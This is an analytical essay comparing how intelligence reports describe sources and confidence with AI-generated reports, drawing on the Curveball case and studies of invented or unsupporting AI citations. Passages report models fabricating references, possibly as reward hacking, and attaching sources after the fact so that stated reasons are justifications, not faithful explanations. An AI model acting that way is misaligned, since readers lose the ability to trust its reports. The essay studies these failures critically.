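# Sourcing and questioning in intelligence analysis compared with explanations generated by AI

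## What readers of intelligence rely on when they cannot check a conclusion

Intelligence analysts at agencies such as the CIA turn information about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects into judgments that policymakers, military planners and law enforcement can act on. Their main output is the analytic product, a finished report that states these judgments for readers outside the office that wrote it. A judgment is a conclusion that an analyst draws from information, analysis and assumptions. For example, an analyst might use an intercepted phone call, which is information, to judge that the caller's government is preparing for war.

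Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write text in much the same form as intelligence analysis, with citations, statements of confidence, step-by-step reasoning and answers to follow-up questions. Intelligence agencies have started to use them this way. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA has used AI to create a report with no human involvement, possibly the first of its kind, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. Senior policymakers already receive some AI-generated products with minimal human involvement, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. Like earlier readers of intelligence, they have to decide how far to believe a conclusion they cannot check.

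### A delegated judgment

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, says in *AI and Expertise* that decisionmakers delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's foreign policy deliberations, and a military planner cannot look at an enemy's missiles firsthand, so the service recruits people with access to the deliberations and photographs the missiles from space.

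The reader lacks time and expertise as well as access to the evidence. An analyst may have spent years on one country's navy, while the official who reads the report may have a few minutes for it. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) describes readers who work under time and accountability pressure, and points out that the vast majority of substantive intelligence rests on human judgment under deep uncertainty. So even a reader with every intercept and photograph would have to weigh them, and would need the analyst's expertise to do it well.

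The analyst depends on other people too. In *National security intelligence activity*, Miller uses the notion of joint epistemic action, in which several people act together to gain knowledge, to examine how intelligence is collected, analysed and disseminated. An analyst who writes that a foreign minister opposes a war has usually never met the minister, and relies on a case officer who relies on a source.

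The delegation has a limit. When nobody can know the answer, such as what a foreign leader will do next, policymakers insist on being the "analysts of last resort", in the words of CIA's *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, and analysts do well to accept this. But an official who overrules an analyst has formed a second opinion without checking the first.

Events often don't show whether a judgment was sound. If a general gives a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses, the general may have judged poorly or been unlucky, and one battle is not enough to tell which. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, uses this example and gives the standard remedy of collecting many judgments and checking whether the 70 percent predictions come true about 70 percent of the time. This is hard to do in national security because important events are rare, practitioners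 seldom state explicit probabilities, and the most important judgments are often classified.

Some intelligence judgments are never confirmed or refuted. In 2007 a US National Intelligence Estimate, the most prominent kind of US analytic product, assessed that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program. The halt lay in the past, so in principle someone could have confirmed it, but the available information was not enough to prove it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) cite this case in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* and also complain that US agencies had never systematically measured how accurate their estimates were. The agencies do grade tradecraft, meaning the methods by which analysts produce and present their work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, says it tests hundreds of finished products against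 its analytic standards. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman write in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that, in their experience, many people inside the agencies prefer such critical review to scientific measurement of forecasts. A reader who wants to know how often a given office is right will therefore seldom find a figure. In War on the Rocks, a national security outlet, an analyst told policymakers bluntly that analysts will inevitably make mistakes and need the reader's trust anyway.

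### Three aids to trust

Readers who cannot check a conclusion can still look at its grounds. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive that governs US analytic products, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain they are and why, and keep information apart from assumptions and judgments. An invented paragraph in this style might run:

> The navy will probably move its second submarine squadron to the northern port before the end of March. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. It rests mainly on a port official with direct access to berthing schedules, whose past reports have proved accurate but who may exaggerate to please his handler. Satellite images from 4 January show new fuel lines at the port. We assume that the lines will serve submarines; if they serve tankers, the move is less likely. No source has reported an order to the squadron.

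Readers who cannot check a conclusion rely first on descriptions of its sources. The remark about the official's access, record and motives is a source descriptor, which briefly explains what affects one source's quality or credibility. The word "mainly" conveys a little of what belongs in a source summary statement, which describes the strength of all the sources together and identifies the most important ones. A real product would also have numbered endnotes, called source reference citations, that identify each source closely enough for a reader to find it. Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, all of these are meant to help readers make an informed assessment of the quality and scope of the sources.

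The second aid is a statement of likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and on the directive's scale "probably" means 55 to 80 percent. Confidence is how sound the analyst thinks the basis for the judgment is. Confidence can be high even when likelihood is not, as when someone who has examined a coin carefully is highly confident that heads has an even chance. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so the invented paragraph states them in separate sentences.

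Questioning is the third aid. Before a product goes out, other people in the agency review it. They might ask how the analyst knows that the official saw the schedules himself, or what else could explain the fuel lines. The reader sees little of this. The alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed "do not travel with the document", according to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*. But the reader knows that somebody questioned the work and that the analyst had to answer.

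None of the three aids shows that a judgment is true. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that analysts could follow excellent tradecraft and still produce inaccurate estimates. Mandel and Tetlock argue that agencies adopted many of their methods because respected insiders endorsed them, without testing whether the methods improve judgment. Both criticisms are fair and limit what a reader should infer from a well-presented report, but the aids still have some value. A reader who learns that a forecast depends on one man with a motive to exaggerate has a reason to discount it that the forecast alone would not provide.

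### How a language model produces the matching text

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust in training. The model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and developers then train it on tasks and conversations, with rewards for better answers. Unless developers add other software, everything in the output comes from this token-by-token procedure, including citations and phrases such as "moderate confidence".

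The model's parameters contain nothing about last week's ship movements, so developers add retrieval to cover such events. Software searches the web or a private collection, often with queries the model generated, and adds passages from the documents it finds to the model's input. The model then generates an answer with markers that point to those passages. A deep research agent repeats the search many times before it writes a long report with citations. A model can also generate a reference without retrieval, from patterns in its parameters, and the two kinds of reference may look alike.

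*From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) describes a small, tightly controlled system that runs malicious software on an isolated machine, records what the software does and gives each piece of evidence a confidence label. A file's digital fingerprint, for example, is upgraded to "corroborated" once an outside malware database confirms it. A language model then receives this evidence and nothing else. For one sample of the malicious program AgentTesla, the model wrote a report of 16 statements. Fifteen of them cited a supporting item from the evidence, and none cited an item that did not exist. An analyst validates the report before anyone uses it. The confidence labels come from an earlier stage of the software, whereas a general chatbot usually just generates a word such as "likely" itself.

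Many current models also write a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the trace as generated content, like the answer. The model produces the trace token by token, and the trace then becomes part of the input from which it generates the answer. Models can also reason between searches, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. Outsiders cannot always read the trace. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens from developers who connect their own software to its models, and Anthropic returns the reasoning to such developers in encrypted form.

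Suppose an AI wrote the submarine report, and a reader asks why it gives so much weight to the port official. The software sends the model the conversation so far along with the new question, and the model generates a reply. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* describes this cycle, in which each output becomes part of a later input. That input may or may not include the earlier reasoning trace. In OpenAI's example of a multi-step conversation, questions and answers carry over from each step to the next, but the reasoning tokens do not. A newer version of Anthropic's *Context windows* lists recent Claude models for which earlier reasoning stays in the input by default. In both cases, the model generates new text when the question arrives. It does not look up a record of how it produced the first answer, unless the trace counts as one.

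### Justification and faithful explanation

Whether a trace counts as such a record depends on a distinction that also applies to people, between a reason that supports a decision and the reason that produced it. Suppose a man turns down a flat because the letting agent was rude to him, but tells his partner that the rent was too high, which is also true. When his partner gets the rent reduced by a fifth, he still does not want the flat.

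The rent was a justification, which is a reason that would support the decision even if it did not cause it. A faithful explanation names what caused the decision, here the agent's rudeness. The same statement can be both a justification and a faithful explanation. When it is only a justification, anyone who relies on it will wrongly predict what happens if the stated reason changes, as the partner did.

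Researchers make the same distinction for language models. *State over Tokens* (2025) defines a reasoning trace as plausible if it convinces human readers and lays out a valid path to the answer, and as faithful if it reflects the true causal process behind the output. A trace can be plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

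Readers of intelligence mostly cannot check the reasoning for themselves, so they need a justification that reflects how the analyst reached the judgment. Readers of a mathematical proof don't need to know how the mathematician found it, because they can check each step. Readers of intelligence see a few sources out of many and trust that the judgment was based on those. If they later learn that the port official was lying, they need to know whether the forecast depended on what he said, and they cannot learn this from a justification that played no part in producing the forecast.

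### From the same form to the same job

The case for letting AI output take the place of an analyst's sourcing and answers has five steps.

1. The reader cannot check the conclusion.
2. Described sources, stated likelihood and confidence, and questioning by reviewers let the reader judge the grounds for it.
3. They do so only if the source exists, supports the claim and was in fact used; if stated confidence tracks accuracy; if the stated reasons bear on the judgment; and if whoever answers questions knows how the work was done and bears a cost for misleading.
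4. AI output has the same form.
5. So AI output can do the same job.

The conditions in step 3 are easiest to see when they fail. If the port official does not exist, the careful account of his access and motives is worse than no account. He may exist but have talked only about repairs to the berths, so the citation is real but does not support the claim. Or he may have said what the paragraph attributes to him, but the analyst had settled on the forecast weeks earlier and then looked for a source to cite. In that case, readers learn little from his report about how the analyst reached the forecast.

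"Probably" is informative only if the events it describes happen about 55 to 80 percent of the time, and "high confidence" only if such judgments hold up better than those made with low confidence. The analyst's confidence should also depend on the reasons given. If the fuel lines turn out to serve tankers, the analyst should become less sure of the move. Reviewers learn more from questioning the person who did the work than a spokesman who read the file an hour ago, even if the spokesman answers smoothly. The person who did the work can say what nearly changed the conclusion and will lose reputation if the answer is false. Human analysts do not always meet these conditions either.

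Step 4 is largely true today, though the form requires more than footnotes. McMahon (2024), a senior US intelligence analyst, set out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* what an AI tool would have to supply for an analyst to meet two of the nine US tradecraft standards. The tool must cite source documents that the analyst can open, mark exact quotations, and separate facts from descriptions of them. If a surveillance team watched a suspect drive through stop lights and go the wrong way up a one-way street, the output must give those details, not just report that the suspect drove "evasively". Software can produce text in this format on request.

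*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (July 2026), a review of work on AI in those two fields, criticizes researchers for often treating a report's layout as if it were the whole job. It distinguishes drafting a report from verified intelligence production, in which every claim is traceable to a source, confidence levels match accuracy, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst checks for errors. None of the papers it reviewed showed a language model system fully meeting that standard. Those papers tested earlier models than the best ones now available, and the lack of a demonstration does not prove that no system can meet the standard. Step 5 requires the conditions in step 3 to hold for AI, and step 4 does not show that they do.

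## How intelligence reports describe their sources

### An estimate that rested on one informant

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier estimates, they had said only that it could have them. They changed their minds mainly because of a claim that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile plants, out of sight of inspectors. After the war, investigators found no evidence of such plants. Two suspicious trailers that coalition troops had captured were almost certainly hydrogen generators.

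In the estimate, the agencies attributed the claim to "multiple sensitive sources". The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of that presidential inquiry's 2005 report, explains how misleading this was. One man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, had supplied about 100 reports on the plants, and three other people had supplied one each. Defense officials had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again two months later. Another retracted his story in 2003.

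The agencies also knew little about Curveball himself. He had appeared in a German refugee center in 1999, according to CBS News reporting summarized by the National Security Archive. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, refused to let Americans do the same, and passed the results to the Defense Department's human intelligence service. That service never tried to vet him, because its officials saw themselves as a conduit and thought vetting was the analysts' job. The estimate described him as "an Iraqi defector deemed credible". The WMD Commission concluded that the drafters apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible. A lay reader would have taken the phrase to mean that they trusted him.

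Some people who dealt with Curveball doubted him. A Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him in May 2000 and noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none. In early 2001 that service reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. A second foreign service wrote in April 2002 that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. CIA weapons analysts knew of these warnings but still trusted him because his account was detailed, technically sound and apparently corroborated. When satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took, the analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up to deceive anyone watching by satellite.

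In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief later said that he passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other reporting supported the estimate. Nearly all of the reporting came from Curveball, and if a senior CIA officer could not tell, a policymaker was unlikely to notice. Analysts had been more candid in December 2000, when they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and warned that they could not confirm it. By October 2002 the text no longer included the fact that there was a single source. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeated the claim at the United Nations in February 2003 without having heard of the doubts. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

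The Commission allowed that policymakers might have believed Curveball even with a full description of him. They would at least have known the risk.

### What Directive 206 requires

Intelligence Community Directive 206, which ODNI issued in October 2007 and revised in 2015, governs how analysts describe their sources. Each agency nominates the types of product that the directive covers, which must convey assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information.

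An analyst must add a source reference citation whenever the text cites a source directly, as in "according to a port official", or when a specific judgment, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on a source. The second requirement is demanding because the analyst has to know which reports that part of the analysis depends on. Material that is merely relevant goes in a separate, optional list of appended references, each with a short explanation of why it is included. Analysts may not use that list just to show how much they read.

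Each citation is an endnote with nine elements. The example here continues the invented submarine report.

| Element | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Classification of the citation itself | Secret |
| Originator, author or publisher | Agency A |
| Unambiguous identifier | A-0147-26 |
| Title | Berthing plans at the northern port |
| Date | 9 January 2026 |
| Page number, if there is one | 2 |
| Classification of the information used | Secret |
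| Classification of the whole source document | Top Secret |
| Source descriptor, unless it is in the main text | Port official with direct access to berthing schedules |

The first eight mostly identify the document and specify who may see it. The identifier has to be precise enough for a reader with the right clearance to retrieve the report. If the publisher later withdraws the report, the identifier should also make it easier to find every product that used it. In the case of the fabricator's report in 2002, nobody found those products in time.

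Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. If three later reports repeat information from a cable, analysts should cite the cable, since readers might otherwise mistake the four documents for four pieces of evidence. This rule would not have exposed Curveball, whose 100 reports were all original. A list of citations shows how many documents the analysts used, but not how many people or sensors supplied the information in them.

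A source descriptor can cover a source's access, track record, motives and expertise, whether anyone has validated the source, and whether an adversary may be using the source to deceive. The analyst picks the factors that matter to the particular judgment. The directive also calls for a descriptor when the information is much older or newer than the document that contains it. Descriptors should preferably go in the main text, where a busy reader will see them.

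A source summary statement should describe the strengths and weaknesses of the sourcing and explain which sources corroborate or contradict each other. In 2002 such a statement might have read: "Nearly all our information on mobile plants comes from one defector whom US officers have been unable to debrief. Three other people have supplied one report each, and one of them is a known fabricator." Readers would have taken longer to learn this from endnotes. ODNI requires citations but only "strongly encourages" summary statements, so an analyst may leave out the part that would be most useful to most readers.

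Because some sources change or disappear, agencies must keep a record of any editable web page, phone call or chat transcript their analysts cite for at least a year. For a product with a stated time horizon, such as a National Intelligence Estimate, the agency keeps the record for the length of that horizon or five years, whichever is shorter. In a crisis, analysts can send out a product without full sourcing, and readers may act on it before they see the sources. Analysts must reissue the product with full sourcing as soon as feasible, and within 30 days at most.

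### Information, assumptions and judgments

Descriptions of sources are of little use if readers cannot tell which sentences come from the sources. In Directive 203, which contains ODNI's analytic standards, the first tradecraft standard covers sources and methods, and the third covers separating information from assumptions and judgments.

The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that analysts use to frame or support an argument. Analysts should state an assumption openly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change the judgment.

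In a memorandum on the Iraqi plants, the CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the plants were well hidden. The information was that inspectors had searched for years and found nothing. The drafters assumed that the plants existed, and so judged that Iraq had hidden them well. If they had written the assumption down, they would have had to add that, if it was false, the searches were evidence that there was nothing to find.

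These rules may change. An archived page of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* has a note that all the policies are under review. A 2026 intelligence bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee includes a section on analytic standards for products that draw on every type of source.

### One claim with three amounts of sourcing

Suppose the analyst supports the submarine forecast with only the first eight elements in the table. The reader learns that Agency A issued a report in January and that someone with the right clearance can retrieve it, but not whether the report contains an intercepted order or dockside gossip. The serial number and classification may even make the forecast look better founded than it is.

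Now the analyst adds the descriptor of the port official, which covers his access, record and motive to exaggerate, and notes that he described the plan in November. A reader can infer that the official would know which berths the port had reserved, but not necessarily what the navy had ordered. His information was two months old when Agency A published it, so the plan may have changed. The reader can also ask the analyst whether anyone at naval headquarters has said the same.

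Finally the analyst adds a summary statement:

> This assessment cites thirteen reports, eleven of them from the port official. A harbor pilot independently described the cleared berths. Satellite images show new fuel lines but not which ships will use them. We have no source in naval headquarters.

The thirteen endnotes draw on only two people and a set of images. The reader can also work out that if the official were lying, the remaining evidence would be some fuel lines and a pilot's remark about empty berths, neither of which points specifically to submarines. Every version of the forecast uses the word "probably", but only the summary statement lets a reader see how much the forecast depends on the official.

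### What the descriptions leave out

Analysts seldom meet the people they describe. Directive 206 requires them to take their descriptions of intelligence and diplomatic sources from the collectors' reports, and to flag and justify any substantial change. They may write their own descriptions of public sources. The rule stops analysts from making a favored source look better without saying so, but it also means that anything the collectors missed will be missing from the analysts' descriptions. In Curveball's case, the collectors had not checked him, and the CIA did not share its messages about his behavior with analysts at other agencies. An analyst at one of those agencies who followed today's directive exactly might have found nothing about the hangover or the disappearance to copy.

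Better source descriptions would not necessarily have helped inside the CIA either, because its weapons analysts knew of the warnings and discounted them. The directive makes it harder to hide that a report depends on one man, but an analyst who believes him is likely to write a summary statement that reflects that belief.

Source descriptions also lose detail because of secrecy. An endnote should not be more highly classified than the text it supports, so analysts can leave out elements as long as a reader with suitable access can still find the source. Copies for readers with lower clearances may have less detailed sourcing or none. When an agency releases a product to the public, it removes the sourcing. The agency keeps the full version on file, which helps later investigators but not a member of the public who wants to know what the product is based on.

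### When an AI contributed

In December 2024 ODNI supplemented Directive 206 with Standard 206-01, which covers how to cite public information, commercial data and the intelligence that agencies derive from them. According to Federal News Network, the standard replaced a non-public version from 2017 and applies to products that combine this material with secret sources. Pangea Research explains in its guide to the standard that this was also the first version with rules for citing AI.

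Those rules cover both generative AI and systems that sort or label data. The checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* has analysts record the tool's name, the model version, relevant settings, where the training data came from, and performance measures such as precision and recall. For a program that searches satellite images for submarines, precision is the share of flagged images that actually show one, and recall is the share of all images showing submarines that the program flagged.

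Source descriptors can give much less information about a chatbot than about other sources. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces two of the standard's sample descriptors. One describes a think tank's website and includes a warning that its guest authors do factual research but often write from the think tank's policy position. The other, for a generative AI platform, gives the platform's name and the prompt, which asked for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic.

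The think tank's descriptor gives readers a reason to discount what they read. The sample AI descriptor is a useful record of how somebody obtained the text, but it does not help readers judge the text's accuracy, as a descriptor of a human source would. A reader who enters the same prompt may get a different answer, and the request for citations from National Geographic is not evidence that the magazine published what the answer attributes to it.

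How much an analyst should disclose about an AI tool depends on whether the tool counts as a source. Pangea Research interprets the standard as treating AI tools as sources, with training data corresponding to a source's access and the accuracy rate to its reliability. Directive 206 allows this reading because it defines a source broadly enough to include any originator of material that affects the basis for analysis. On this view, the analyst should give the reader a citation, a descriptor and a saved copy of the output, since a chatbot's answer is easily lost.

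The comparison with a human source is weak for a general chatbot. The port official has specific access because he sees the schedules, but an analyst usually cannot tell which part of a language model's training data led to a given statement. Suppose a chatbot's answer includes the claim that the northern port has a dry dock. If the claim came from a trade journal, the analyst should cite the journal, both because Directive 206 calls for the most original source where possible and because Standard 206-01 requires analysts to say where data came from when the provider did not create it. If no document turns up, the chatbot is the only source for the claim, and an accurate descriptor would have to say that its basis is unknown, so most analysts would do better to leave it out.

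Calling the AI a source can also recreate the Curveball problem. If a model summarizes the port official's eleven reports and the analyst cites the summary alongside them, the summary looks like corroboration even though its information comes from the same official.

An AI that translates, searches or sorts is better described as a method. The analyst then cites the original documents and separately explains what the AI did to them, as Directive 203's first standard requires for methods in general. The explanation should cover the input material, the task, the system's version and its error rate on similar material. Suppose a program searches 4,000 intercepted messages and passes 60 to the analyst, and its recall on such messages is 80 percent, meaning that it discards one relevant message in five on average. The submarine report's remark that no source has reported an order to the squadron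 is then weaker than it looks, because the program may have discarded a message that reported one. Readers could not learn this from an endnote that cites only the 60 messages.

The term "method" can cover almost any use of AI. An analyst could write that AI "assisted with processing" when a model had chosen which reports mattered and drafted the forecast. In that case the model did an author's work, and the reader should know which judgments it drafted, what material it had, who compared the draft with the sources and what that person changed. The clearest case is the CIA report that Semafor described, which was produced with no human involvement.

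ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Directive 505, keeps US intelligence personnel responsible and accountable for analysis that draws on AI, so an AI cannot be an author in the sense of someone who answers for the work. The directive also requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless security, operations or the protection of sources and methods prevents this. A watermark meets this requirement, but it looks the same whether the AI translated one intercept or wrote every judgment, so it tells readers little beyond the fact that AI was involved. Free public AI is exempt from nearly all of the directive, including the duty to notify, if an agency has not modified it and uses it lawfully on the same terms as everyone else.

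One AI system may translate the intercepts, supply the detail about the dry dock and draft the forecast for the same report. No single label fits, so the analyst should disclose each contribution where it occurs. Federal News Network reports that Standard 206-01 acknowledges that new technologies may not fit its categories. Drafting is the hardest contribution to disclose well. Directive 206 requires a citation wherever a judgment depends on a source. Analysts can usually identify, if imperfectly, which reports their own judgments depended on, but when they adopt a judgment that a model drafted, they start with only the endnotes it generated.

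## Whether an AI's citations exist, support its claims and were used

An analyst who adopts a judgment from an AI draft has to decide how far to trust the endnotes cited for it. Suppose the draft cites an article in a shipping journal for the claim that a northern port has a dry dock. If no such article exists, the reference is a hallucinated citation.

The article may exist but report only that the port authority once asked for bids to build a dock. The citation then fails on citation support, which is whether the source backs the claim. Or the article may describe the dock just as the draft does, but the model had learned the fact in training and attached the article afterwards because the words matched. That source supports the claim, but the citation fails on citation faithfulness, which is whether the source influenced the answer. Researchers call this failure post-rationalization.

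Anyone can check in seconds whether a cited web page exists. Checking whether the page supports the AI's claim requires reading it. Whether the AI used the page to produce the claim is the hardest to check, because a citation it relied on can look identical to one it added afterwards to justify the claim.

### Invented web addresses

A cited link can fail because the model invented it or because a real page has since disappeared. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) cite Pew Research Center figures showing that about a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 have disappeared. To tell dead links from invented ones, their software requested each address as a browser would, then looked for any that failed in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a failed link as dead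 if the archive had a copy from any date, since the page must once have existed, and as invented if it had none.

They applied this test to the answers ten AI systems with web search gave to 100 research questions. The systems invented between 3 and 13 percent of their addresses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, and Google's deep research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest. The others were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Gemini 2.5 models with ordinary search, four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's deep research agent.

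The two deep research agents together invented 10.7 percent of their addresses, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight ordinary search models. This is weak evidence against deep research agents in general, because nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses came from Google's agent. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 percent, less than any of the ordinary search models from OpenAI or Google. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, but could not see inside it to check.

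OpenAI's agent gave about 41 addresses per question, so a report with 40 citations is a realistic case. If each citation independently has a 3 percent chance of being invented, such a report will contain an average of 1.2 invented citations (40 × 0.03), and the chance that all 40 exist is about 30 percent (0.97⁴⁰). If the chance is 13 percent, the average is 5.2 and the chance that all 40 exist is about 0.4 percent. Invented citations probably cluster in certain reports, which makes a report with no invented citations more likely than calculated here but does not change the average.

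Developers have since replaced all these systems, and newer ones do better. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, used much the same test on conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 prompts to models from 2026, including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok-4.3. In both cases they classed about 1 to 2 percent of the cited addresses as invented. At 2 percent, about 45 percent of reports with 40 citations would have no invented ones.

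Even 2 percent may be too high. In the ChatGPT conversations, the test marked 3,277 addresses as invented, but the search engine had returned 3,190 of them. The model therefore didn't invent those, and most were probably real pages that disappeared before the archive copied them. Rao and colleagues call their own rates lower bounds, but the same error would have inflated them, perhaps by a point or two. The best systems in their study may therefore have invented very few addresses, though Google's agent, at 13 percent, clearly invented many.

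### References from memory

A model without a search tool can only generate references from its parameters, and how well this works depends on the subject. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law. Working from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai statutes and invented none, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Statutes, however, form a fixed list that many documents quote. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10 to 98 percent for references to medical papers. The five models first released in 2026 together fabricated 35 percent of their references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of the 26, partly because it answered only about half the time. Questions about an obscure foreign port are likely to be more like the medical test than the legal one.

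Newer AI models can invent more references even as they improve in other ways. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cited far more sources than their predecessors when tested offline, so each answer contained more fake references. The paper conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that the models still produce citations when the tool is missing. An agency that ran such a model on a closed network without a search tool would recreate these conditions.

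*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes a related explanation. Training rewards answers that look well supported, and a fabricated reference looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who does not check it. Checking references takes a lot of resources, so most training pipelines don't include it.

### Software that checks links

Checking that a web address exists, at least, takes little effort. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line tool that sorts addresses into live, dead, probably invented and unknown. They gave it to three models along with 435 questions and let the models correct their own citations before answering. The share of failed links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

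Those figures are slightly too good. In the same experiment, 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final addresses were listed as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 0.6 percent. The tool also could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, although most of the pages in a sample checked more closely were live. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

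AI checkers can also reject real sources. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested checkers on genuine legal citations that were missing from a free online database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of them as invented, and a Claude Opus 4.8 agent flagged 11 percent. The better checkers also searched for the case elsewhere.

An intelligence agency holds its own reports, so it can check each identifier in an AI's endnotes against its files. A report missing from those files is much stronger evidence of invention than a missing web page would be. Better still, the agency can restrict the model to citing documents that its software has retrieved from the files. Rao and colleagues note that retrieval from a known collection rules out invented addresses by construction.

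### Official reports with invented references

Several governments have published references to work that does not exist. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes a US government assessment of children's health that cited nonexistent studies. The Washington Post found that dozens of the assessment's footnotes contained "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations. South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated.

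The case closest to intelligence work involves ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which publishes reports on current threats. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect. ENISA corrected some of the links in a later version. George describes the faulty references in ENISA's reports as AI-generated "or otherwise erroneous", so some of the 26 may not have been invented. George notes no public case of AI-generated citations undermining a nuclear assessment. Most such assessments are secret, though, so outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one.

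In both the South African and the European document, more than nine in ten references appear to have been sound, which makes spot checks unreliable. A reader who opened five of ENISA's 492 footnotes at random would have had about a three in four chance of finding nothing wrong. Academic work shows the same pattern. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) finds that invented references are spread across many papers, each with a modest proportion, rather than concentrated in a few. The share of papers with at least one invented reference has risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection.

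### Real pages that do not back the claim

The article about the port authority's call for bids would pass a link checker. Someone has to compare the claim with the page to catch that error, and researchers who want to do this thousands of times usually use a language model.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions with reports, using a web search tool. Their software split each report into sentences, paired every sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. A sentence failed if the page contradicted it or lacked the information, or if the judge's verdict was uncertain. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions.

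For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the models' claims, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, yet the cited pages supported just 48 percent of its claims.

The test was strict and may have been unfair in one respect. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, although the model may have attached it only to the last sentence. Some of the failures therefore result from where the citation was placed.

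Onweller and colleagues found that the models' citations supported fewer of their claims when the models could search more. When the models could search at most twice, the cited pages supported about 80 percent of the claims by both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When they could search up to 150 times, the figure was 58 percent for Claude and 17 percent for GPT-5.4, though the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts from different pages as the material accumulates. If so, citations may most need checking in the long reports that look best researched.

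Other tests give different figures. On DeepResearch Bench, which supplied the 100 questions in Rao and colleagues' study, citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent across systems. Rao and colleagues report that the best system on DRACO, another test of deep research systems, scored only 65 percent for citation quality. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) at JPMorganChase had four deep research agents write reports on large US companies. GPT-5 divided the reports into separate claims, and GPT-4.1 compared each claim with the page it cited. If the software could not extract the page, another model searched the web for the source.

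The table gives the percentage scores of the four products on two of these tests.

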